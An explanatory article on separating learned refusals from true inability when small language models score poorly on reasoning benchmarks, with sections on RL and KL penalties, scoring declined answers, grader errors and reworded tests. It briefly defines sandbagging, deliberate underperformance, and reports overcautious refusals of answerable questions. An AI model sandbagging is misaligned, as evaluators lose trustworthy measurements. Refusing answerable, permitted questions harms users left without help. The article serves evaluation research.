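# How to tell refusals learned in reinforcement learning from missing ability when a small model scores badly on reasoning tests

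## What a low reasoning score can mean

Language models are programs that write text one small piece, or token, at a time. Researchers test their reasoning by giving them problems with known answers, from school arithmetic to logic puzzles, and measuring the share they get right. Small models, with up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), tend to score lower than large ones. Some low scores occur because later training has made a model decline, hedge or stop early on problems it can solve, although the usual interpretation is that the model can't solve them.

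A reasoning test might include a typical school problem, such as how much water a chemist must add to 10 litres of 30 per cent acid to dilute it to 12 per cent. The mixture holds 3 litres of acid, which is 12 per cent of 25 litres, so the answer is 15 litres. A small model might respond differently on four runs. On the first it subtracts 12 from 30 and answers 18, on the second it writes "I don't know", and on the third it declines to help with corrosive chemicals. On the fourth it finds the 3 litres of acid and the total of 25 litres, but stops before the final subtraction. A grading program that checks for the number 15 gives all four responses zero. The 18 is some evidence of a wrong method, and the unfinished solution is good evidence of a right one. The other two responses give almost no evidence about method, so a score that lumps all four together gives at best a lower bound on what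 the model can do.

### The stages of post-training

The source of an "I don't know" depends on how developers built the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence of training stages, though the details vary between models.

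Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning (RL). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely by lowering the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to response y given prompt x. Training does this for demonstrated refusals in the same way as for demonstrated solutions. Developers often have a larger "teacher" model write some of the demonstrations for a small model, so the small model can pick up the teacher's habit of declining before RL begins.

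In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which developers first train on people's choices between responses. Its scores reflect tone and caution as well as correctness. Direct preference optimization, a related form of preference training, uses the same kind of choices without a separate reward model. It is not RL in the sense described here, so a refusal learned that way is not strictly a product of RL.

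Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits mathematics and code because a program can check each answer and return a reward such as +1 or −1. A common algorithm samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers are right, those two score above the group's average, and training makes them more likely. If all eight are wrong, they score the same, so the comparison can't guide training. This makes it hard to train small models on difficult problems. An answer of "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer unless the designers give abstention a separate reward.

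Reward alone could pull a model a long way from the text it used to produce. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's responses have moved from those of a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before the training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as:

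average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The setting β controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. In the ideal solution, each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives worked solutions a probability of 60 per cent and "I don't know" 2 per cent, a ratio of 30 to 1, and the reward favours "I don't know" by one point. With β at 1, worked solutions are still more likely by about 11 to 1, but with β at 0.2, "I don't know" is more likely by about 5 to 1. The two are equally likely at a β of roughly 0.29, and Li and Liu point out that crossing such a threshold can make a change in behaviour look sudden.

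The same formula explains how an ability could survive a learned refusal. Two responses with equal rewards keep their old ratio of probabilities. If the reward model scores right and wrong solutions equally and scores abstention higher, right solutions stay as common relative to wrong ones as they were before. This is the ideal case. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so it can make the model worse at solving problems as well as more likely to refuse them. The penalty also preserves the reference model's existing behavior, including any refusals learned in supervised fine-tuning.

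### Kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any response without a gradable answer. The types below can look alike in a table of scores but have different causes.

| Kind | What happens | How RL can cause it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task; a safety refusal cites harm or policy | A reward model that favours caution | Supervised examples of declining; a filter outside the model that substitutes a stock message |
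| Abstention | The model declines and cites uncertainty or missing information | A reward that places abstention above a wrong answer | Supervised examples; a question that really does lack information |
| Hedging | The response offers qualifications or several candidates and commits to none | A reward model that favours guarded wording | Supervised examples of guarded wording |
| Early stopping | The model ends its response before reaching an answer | A reward that favours short responses | Short supervised examples |
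| Format failure | The response contains an answer that the grader cannot read | Training on a different answer format | Too little training in following instructions; a rigid grader |
| Truncation | The test's length limit cuts the response off | Only indirectly, by making responses longer | A low limit |

Early stopping and truncation both leave a solution unfinished, but a log of the run shows whether the model produced its own end marker or reached the length limit. Researchers can also easily rule out an outside filter when the model's parameters are public, because they can run the model without the filter. In strategic underperformance, often called sandbagging, the model appears to attempt the task rather than refusing it, but gives worse answers than it could because a low score serves some goal.

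A model can often refuse questions even when it has the ability to answer them. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a large model. The paper studies refusals over flawed information, as distinct from refusals to comply with a request. For one of their two benchmarks, the researchers took 100 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, that every leading model in the study had answered correctly. They then edited the material to introduce defects such as ambiguity, contradiction or missing facts. The mildest edits should still leave a competent reader able to answer. GPT-4o wrongly refused over 60 per cent of the answerable questions, but failed to refuse in only 4.3 per cent of the cases that called for refusal.

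The prompt in that experiment explicitly offered refusal as an option, and the task was reading rather than multi-step reasoning, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to small models solving puzzles. Muhamed and colleagues also report that, across more than 30 models, skill at refusing scales independently of answer accuracy, so a high refusal rate is a poor guide to a model's ability.

### Competence and performance

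Linguists have long had terms for this gap. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and the use of language in concrete situations *performance*. Limited memory, distraction and error can make performance differ from competence. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to infer from it the rules the speaker has mastered.

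Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used two cases from psychology to extend the distinction to machines. In one, babies know something about gravity, but poor motor control hides it, so they drop their toys as if they were ignorant of it. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones.

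The other case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees who grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he did not need to speak to sign, this failure was much better evidence of a missing ability.

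According to Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers tend to apply this lesson only to language models' good scores. They readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom consider that a bad score may hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of treating every failure as a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". They define competence without reference to human knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and describe several things that can prevent a model from showing it.

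A low score can reflect a task demand, a skill the test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Language models had matched average human scores on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?), but their scores fell when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models do badly without a tool for running code. More data will not fully settle this dispute, because someone has to decide whether counting is part of the ability being tested.

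A low score can also mean that the model had too little computation to reach the right answer. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. One test sentence described putting glow sticks in jars and needing larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. Models that write out their reasoning have the same problem when a test allows too few tokens.

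Millière and Rathkopf also describe interference, in which one process inside a network disrupts another. For example, small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) had already learned a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their test scores. A learned refusal would be a similar kind of interference, since the network may still have the mechanism for solving the problem while another process determines its output.

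Researchers disagree about where to look for competence in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates it in the probabilities the model assigns to strings of text, and treats responses to prompts as performance. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case where this helps. A model fresh from pre-training may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. The measure suits grammar and short answers better than the acid problem, because a model may need to write out the steps before 15 becomes likely. A low probability for "15" alone would then reflect the missing steps.

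### What "cannot" means for a model

In a philosophical account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on, Harding and Sharadin propose that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a language model. In practice the effort comes from the tester, who chooses the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the number of samples and any tools. Researchers call this elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is really a claim about a testing configuration.

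Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a finite budget. The answer depends on the rule for choosing tokens, the signal that picks out good answers, and the available computing power. Asking whether a model could *ever* produce the right answer is less helpful because, as they note, language models assign some probability to a great many strings, so almost anything is possible in that sense.

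Suppose a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right solution is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Whether the model "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts the tester allows and whether anyone can pick out the right solution. Some right answers will also be lucky guesses.

One failed test never proves that a model cannot do something, because it covers only one configuration and "cannot" means failure in every configuration within reach. Failures can still add up to a strong case, as they did with Nim, if testers remove the likely obstacles and the model keeps failing. A capability deficit is failure that persists when the tester asks properly, requires an answer and allows adequate room to reach it. Too much retraining, however, would teach the model the skill, and success would then be weak evidence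 of what it could do before.

### Two separate questions

A low score alone doesn't show whether a small model could solve the problems under a stated, reasonable effort or, if it could, whether reinforcement learning is the reason it normally doesn't.

Suppose a small model declines 70 of 100 problems, but solves 50 of those 70 when a new prompt requires an answer. The model already had much of the ability it seemed to lack. To find out where it learned to decline, its developers can use the original prompt to test a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. If that copy declines 68 of the same 100 problems, reinforcement learning added very little to the habit, which more likely came from the fine-tuning demonstrations. If it declines only 4, reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, provided that the developers changed nothing else in between.

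Proof that reinforcement learning caused the refusals also doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems. If the model is forced to answer and nearly all of its answers are wrong, the training may only have replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", and the score would have been just as low without the training.

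## Scoring the questions a model declines

A model's test score depends on how often it answers and how often its answers are right. Suppose a small model takes a test of 200 four-option questions, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 100.

### Coverage and attempted accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, here 100 of 200, or 50 per cent. Attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions it gets right, here 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. Raw accuracy divides the right answers by all the questions, so a declined question costs as much as a wrong one. The three are related because the number of attempts cancels out:

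raw accuracy = right/all = (attempted/all) × (right/attempted) = coverage × attempted accuracy

If a model answers half of 200 four-option questions and gets 60 per cent of those right, its raw accuracy is 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6). A model that attempted all 200 and got 60 right would have the same raw accuracy, but that would be much stronger evidence of missing ability, because random guessing gets about 50 right.

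Full-test accuracy, the share the model would get right if it answered every question, has one more term:

full-test accuracy = raw accuracy + declined share × accuracy on the declined questions

Accuracy on the declined questions is unknown because there are no answers to grade. It must be between 0 and 100 per cent, so accuracy on the full test must lie between the raw score and the raw score plus the share of questions declined.

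| Accuracy on the 100 declined questions | Full-test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% (every one wrong) | 30% |
| 25% (random guessing) | 42.5% |
| 60% (same as the attempted questions) | 60% |
| 100% (every one right) | 80% |

The worst-case bounds are therefore 30 and 80 per cent. They don't depend on why the model declined, and the gap between them equals the share of questions it declined. If a model declines 5 per cent of a test, the bounds are only 5 points apart, but a model that declines half could be weak or strong. The bounds also apply only to these 200 questions. Another set of similar questions would give somewhat different counts, and with only 100 attempts, the 60 per cent score on attempted questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points.

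### Why attempted accuracy is not ability

The 60 per cent leaves out the refusals, so it matches the model's real ability only if the model would do equally well on the questions it declined. If it declines when it is unsure, those questions are probably harder for it. At 30 per cent accuracy on them, its full-test accuracy would be 45 per cent. A model can also decline because of a question's subject, as one did when it refused to discuss corrosive chemicals in the acid problem, and the declined questions might then be easy. At 90 per cent accuracy on them, its full-test accuracy would be 75 per cent.

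Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among cases that look alike in the records. Answers that a model withholds because they would probably be wrong fit this description. Collecting more attempted questions would not solve the problem, because they would still include none of the questions the model avoids.

Accuracy on attempted questions is easy to inflate. A model that answers one question correctly and declines 199 scores 100 per cent. Partly for this reason, *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal as wrong. The rule scores every model on the same number of questions, and it suits an exam that measures correct answers. But it also penalises some sensible refusals. When the researchers removed the images from questions, some GPT-5 models replied that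 the figure was missing, and these replies counted as wrong.

*GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, does the opposite and leaves refusals out. It reports how many responses are missing and repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common response to that item. This tests one assumption about the missing answers, whereas the worst-case bounds allow for any assumption. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports accuracy on the questions a model answers, but recommends reading it alongside the abstention rate. For the 200-question test, that would mean reporting 60 per cent accuracy on the questions answered and a 50 per cent abstention rate.

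### How graders lose the distinction

These calculations require the tester to know which responses were refusals. Grading software can lose that information in several ways.

A parser, the part of a grading program that extracts the answer, may look for a letter from A to D, find none in "I can't help with that", and log a format error. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much this can distort a result. They tested whether judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, give the same verdict when only the wording of their instructions changes. They gave 25 judges 880 items across four tasks. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, and each judge received each version twice to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. The figures come from a rebuilt version of the benchmark, because the researchers withdrew the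 first after reviewers found faults.

In one task, models judged which of two passages on COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. In 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting the refusals as malformed replies would give a format failure rate of 41.7 per cent. The correct rate was 22.4 per cent, based on the 751 calls it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 per cent of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

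Bellibatlu and colleagues identified refusals from a flag that the company serving the model attaches to each response. Companies use different terms for this flag, so a program that recognises only one company's term would report no refusals for all the others. They also calculated worst-case bounds for their measure, the share of paired prompts on which a judge gave the same verdict under both wordings. For Sonnet on the COVID-19 passages, refusals left 130 pairs undetermined, so the share could be between 0.486 and 0.746. These judges were not small models taking a reasoning test, so their refusal rates don't apply to that case, but a parser can miss refusals in the same way with any model.

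Some parse failures also cluster in one kind of question. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model classify 200 prompts in a fixed format. Its output was invalid for eight, all of them self-harm prompts marked as harmful. Random formatting errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A tester who finds a cluster like this should read the responses before calling them format errors.

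Other programs delete refusals before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined this step while auditing three small models for bias: Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters), Mistral (7.2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about social situations involving an American or North Korean person with a current or past mental health condition, and another asked what action to take in them. Each set produced 360 responses, 120 from each model.

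The filter removed any response that contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or was shorter than 50 characters. It removed 158 responses across both sets, and the researchers count 154 of these as real refusals, all from Llama. Gemma and Mistral each had 120 real answers in each set, but Llama had only 57 in one and 29 in the other. Comparing the three models' scores would therefore mean comparing results on different questions.

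Refusal rates also varied by subject. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76. Kashif and colleagues warn that mentioning North Korea may have triggered refusals related to sanctions, so the gap may not reflect bias about nationality. Whatever the cause, filtering out refusals left far fewer answers about North Koreans than about Americans. Refusals could skew a reasoning test in the same way if a model mainly refused word problems about chemicals or medicine.

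The filter's original search pattern recognised only a straight apostrophe in "can't", so it missed 20 refusals that Llama wrote with a curly one. Without a correction, the filter would have found 71 refusals in the second set instead of 91, and the ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. The filter also wrongly removed four long answers that contained a refusal phrase partway through. This could easily happen on a reasoning test, where a solution to the acid problem might include the words "I can't use the 12 per cent directly, so I first find the amount of acid."

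Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored them with seven bias-measuring tools, four of which were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind, and the other two usually rated a refusal as unbiased. The Llama judge flagged 14 per cent of the refusals in the first set and the Mistral judge about 2 per cent, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less biased. One word-list tool flagged every refusal because it split "can't" in two and had "can" on its list. Keeping refusals in the data therefore isn't enough if the grader has no separate category for them.

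Hedged responses are harder to classify. In the first set, 36 of the responses that passed the filter began with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered the question. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording these separately from both refusals and plain answers. On a reasoning test, a judge might mark "15 litres, or possibly 18" as right because it includes the correct number, or as an abstention because it commits to neither. The tester needs a rule for such cases and a check that the judge follows it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, checked its judge against human labels on 300 responses from two large models. Annotators labelled each response as a full abstention, a partial abstention or neither, and resolved disagreements through discussion.

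### Refusals from outside the model

Scoring rules had a large effect on the published results for Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic used safety classifiers to screen prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Testers who used Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they turned on a fallback that sent the prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers couldn't see it in the answer.

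Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten benchmarks into an index, used the fallback model when it tested Fable 5. The fallback answered on roughly 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5's score of 64.9 includes those answers, so it reflects the two models combined.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, a results page from another testing company, also reports many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice hardly changed its overall index but greatly changed the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

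| Test | With fallback answers | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers to the questions it left unanswered were counted, and 94th when they weren't. Those answers added 37.62 points to Fable 5's own score of 55.56 per cent, so it must have left at least 37.62 per cent of the test unanswered. It therefore answered at most 62.38 per cent of the questions and got at least 55.56/62.38, or about 89 per cent, of those right. Its low score came mostly from the questions it didn't answer.

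The classifiers stopped the prompts before Fable 5 could respond, so the refusals don't show what it had learned to decline in reinforcement learning. They also don't show how it would have done on the blocked questions, since the correct answers to those came from Opus 4.8.

Reports of fallback use should also specify whether they count tasks or tokens. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the successor model scored 85.02 per cent with fallback models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The score fell to 79.03 per cent when the 23 tasks (out of 267) that used a fallback were counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the other seven had failed anyway. For the same model, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models wrote about 4 per cent of the output tokens. This can't be compared directly with the 8 per cent of tasks for Fable 5, because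 tasks vary widely in how many tokens they use.

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, assessed how well Fable 5 did on the tasks it completed separately from how useful it would be in practice. Their benchmark has 203 life-science tasks at three levels: checking data, analysing it and forming hypotheses. Fable 5 completed 108 of the 181 tasks at the first two levels and only 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. Its average score on the analysis tasks it completed was 83.8, higher than the 81.7 of the best model that completed the full set. Huang and colleagues reported its coverage, 56.9 per cent, beside the score and left Fable 5 out of the ranking.

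Huang and colleagues treat the score that counts every refusal as zero as a different quantity and analyze it separately. Multiplying the average score of 83.8 by coverage gives a rough estimate of about 48, although the exact figure depends on how the benchmark weights its tasks. They also used recorded results to calculate the score if Claude Opus 5 took over the tasks that Fable 5 left unanswered. The combination scored 74.9 overall, slightly below the 75.6 that Opus 5 scored alone.

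They also checked whether Fable 5 was more likely to refuse harder tasks, using the scores of eight other models to estimate difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. The refused tasks averaged 0.309 and the answered ones 0.262, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fable 5 refused about half of the tasks in both the easiest and the hardest fifths, and fewer in between. It also refused four tasks on which all eight other models had perfect scores.

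The refusals followed subject matter more closely than difficulty. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of the 32 families of related tasks and none in 16 others. Huang and colleagues say this pattern is compatible with selective safeguards but does not identify the mechanism. They also warn that the lack of a clear difference in difficulty doesn't show that the answers were missing at random. Two groups of tasks can be equally hard for eight other models and still differ in ways that matter for Fable 5.

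### What a score report needs

A useful report counts each attempt once, as right, wrong, declined, truncated or unparseable (a format failure), and separately notes any questions the tester never ran. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions with no correct option, tracks abstentions separately from incomplete and badly formatted responses, because the latter reflect problems with the testing software or with following the format.

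The report should also include the length limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judge 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit can cut off a model that writes an introduction before its verdict, and the grader may then treat the fragment as its answer. Truncated and unparseable responses also widen the worst-case bounds. If a grader can't tell whether an unfinished solution would have been right, that question adds to the upper bound just as a refusal does.

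Testers should report the categories for each question as well as in total. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, recommends recording item by item which correct abstentions the small model has lost compared with its reference model. Totals can hide such changes, because two versions of a model could each decline 100 of the same 200 questions with no overlap. With a record for each question, testers can require answers to exactly the questions the model declined. They can also make question-by-question comparisons between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

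## Changing the test while keeping the model fixed

A tester who suspects that a model has an ability its low score doesn't show can keep the model fixed and change the test. For example, the tester could replace the acid in the acid problem with orange squash and keep the same numbers. Both versions need the same calculation, but the acid version also requires the model to treat a question about a corrosive chemical as harmless. If the model declines the acid version but reliably solves the squash version, it can do the calculation, and something else caused the refusal.

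The argument fails if the easier version allows a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning under test. For example, the model may have seen a squash problem with the same numbers during training and recall the answer, 15. To check, the tester can change the target strength from 12 to 20 per cent. The right answer is then 5 litres, so a model that only remembers 15 will get it wrong.

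If the model fails both versions, that is further evidence that it lacks the ability, though the easier version may still contain an obstacle that the tester missed.

### Smaller models lose more from extra demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes a test's difficulty from its task demands, the extra skills it requires. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the model must also understand a story. Young children often fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simple one. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would likewise hurt less capable models more than capable ones. A weak model that simply lacked the ability should do equally badly on both versions.

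The 13 models tested were all open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten had fewer than 10 billion. Base models have been through pre-training only, so none of these could have learned to refuse in reinforcement learning.

The lower-demand versions used answer probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can calculate the probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The tester can then compare candidate answers without asking the model to write one. A model that would normally write "I don't know" may still give 15 a higher probability than 18.

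| Ability | Lower-demand version | Higher-demand version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (completing a pattern of digits) | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | The model writes the missing digits |
| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers | The model writes an answer |
| Word prediction (the last word of a passage) | Read the word's probability straight after the passage | Read its probability after a prompt that asks which word comes next |
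| Grammar (the better of two sentences) | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" |

In one of the reflective problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but subtracting 10 from 13 gives the tempting answer of $3.

For three of the tasks, Hu and Frank measured the gap between versions in log odds. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), where p is accuracy. A model that gets 60 per cent on the easier version and 20 per cent on the harder one has odds of 1.5 and 0.25. The first is six times the second, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.8. For word prediction, they used the difference between the two log probabilities.

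In all four tasks, the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The link between size and gap was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The Pythia models' gap, however, stayed roughly flat across sizes in both reasoning tasks and in grammar. Hu and Frank tentatively attribute this to the models having been trained on much less data. The OLMo models' gap was also flat in grammar, and neither family did much better than chance on that task when prompted.

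Training time had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogical reasoning and word prediction. On both tasks, the model did well on the easier version earlier in training than on the harder one. A tester who used only the harder version would have concluded that the model acquired the ability later than it did.

Guessing makes the two reasoning results harder to interpret. A model that lacks the ability being tested will still pick the right answer from a pair about half the time, but will almost never write it by chance. This alone creates a large gap between the two scores for weak models, and the gap would shrink as models improved even if the weak ones had no hidden ability. The word prediction and grammar results avoid this problem because both versions use the same kind of comparison. They are better evidence that extra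 demands hide ability in small models, although neither task involves much reasoning.

The reflective problems also show that comparing only two answers can overstate a model's ability. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. The small ones slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but gave much more probability to other, unusual answers. The comparison scores this as a success, even though the small models would rarely write the correct answer.

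A small model that scores badly after reinforcement learning may therefore be able to answer the same questions in a different format, and the test's format may already have lowered its score before any post-training.

### False-belief tests without written answers

Researchers have since used answer probabilities to test a harder kind of inference. In a false-belief test, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone else moves it to a basket. The passage ends with "John believes the book is in the", and the tester compares the model's probabilities for "box" and "basket". The right answer is "box", because John did not see the move.

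In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 41 open-weight models, both base models and versions with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, making 192 passages. In half of them John sees the move and the right answer is "basket", so a model that always favoured the original location would score only 50 per cent. The passages also vary which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so a model can't succeed by favouring the most recent one.

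The models averaged 56.4 per cent, not far above chance. Fourteen of the 41 responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5 per cent, compared with about 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

The models in this test did not have to interpret a question, write an explanation or commit to an answer, and they could not decline. Most still did poorly, which is moderately good evidence that they lacked the ability being tested.

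Instruction tuning made no significant difference to accuracy once Trott and colleagues accounted for model size and amount of training data. If post-training often destroyed this ability, the tuned models should have scored lower. But the comparison covers model families with different training methods, and it could miss a moderate effect or a large one in a few models. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same set of 192 variants to examine the effects of size and post-training.

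Answer probabilities also depend on wording. Models in the Trott study favoured the original location more strongly when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than with "John looks for the book in the". People showed the same tendency, perhaps because "thinks" often suggests that a belief is wrong. A tester who used only one of these endings could mistake this effect of wording for a change in the ability to track beliefs.

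Scores for the two conditions should stay separate for a similar reason. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which scores answers in the same way, found that models were more accurate overall when the character should know where the object is. A model that favours the object's real location will do well on those passages and badly on the false-belief ones, and the average will hide the difference.

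### Caution that looked like inability

Answer probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so testers have to change the question. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, did this with the large models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-Chat (70 billion parameters). They gave each model several tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and ran every test in 15 separate chats.

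GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except one about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round and says they're horrible and that she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on these questions, and GPT-3.5 got almost all of them wrong.

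The models had understood much of the story. Both recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, and nearly all their errors were answers that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, or they might generate the possible explanations but be unable to rank them. They might also rank ignorance as most likely but be too cautious to commit to it, which the researchers called hyperconservatism.

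To find out, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9 per cent of items. Answering the new question takes the same inference about Lisa, but the model doesn't have to state it as fact. Since the story never says what Lisa knew, "unclear" was a defensible answer to the original question, even though people rarely gave it.

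The reworded test still allowed a shortcut. The right answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would get a perfect score. This was a particular concern with LLaMA2, which had done worst on most of the other tests but scored 100 per cent on the original faux pas questions in all but one run.

Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three variants, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no indication. GPT-4's answers followed the evidence. Of its 90 responses to the neutral stories, 42 were unsure, compared with 6 when the remark suggested ignorance and 17 when it suggested knowledge. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had simply switched to a standard answer.

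LLaMA2's answers did not clearly differ between the neutral stories and those that implied knowledge, though the evidence for no difference was weak. LLaMA2 also reported an offensive remark in every story, whereas people did so in about 19 per cent of the neutral ones. Its high score on the original test probably came at least partly from a bias towards seeing offence and ignorance. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, because GPT-4 lost marks for being cautious while LLaMA2's bias raised its score.

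The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference, but it does not show what caused the caution. Strachan and colleagues suggest that it may come from OpenAI's measures to reduce fabricated content and overreliance on the model, including training against hallucination. RLHF is a plausible cause, but they did not vary the training. Testing that explanation would require comparing GPT-4 with a version trained without RLHF.

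The results for small models were less clear. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat often gave unusable responses, such as repeating the question. The researchers generated new responses to replace these, but unusable ones were so common that they reported only the 70-billion-parameter model's results in the main paper. Like attempted accuracy, a score calculated after replacing unusable responses leaves out how often the model fails to answer.

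Rewording a test can also add demands. GPT models did almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories but poorly on altered ones, such as a version with transparent containers. Strachan and colleagues gave the altered versions to 757 people, who failed half of them too. Some researchers had taken the models' failures as proof that they only recognise familiar stories, but a transparent container also requires the reader to consider what a character can see as well as what the character believes, so failure may have more than one cause.

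De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that models trained with RLVR to reason before answering coped better with altered stories. They think this is more because the models found the right solution more reliably than because they reasoned in a new way. If they are right, earlier models failed on some altered stories because the stories made extra demands that those models could not handle consistently.

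### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

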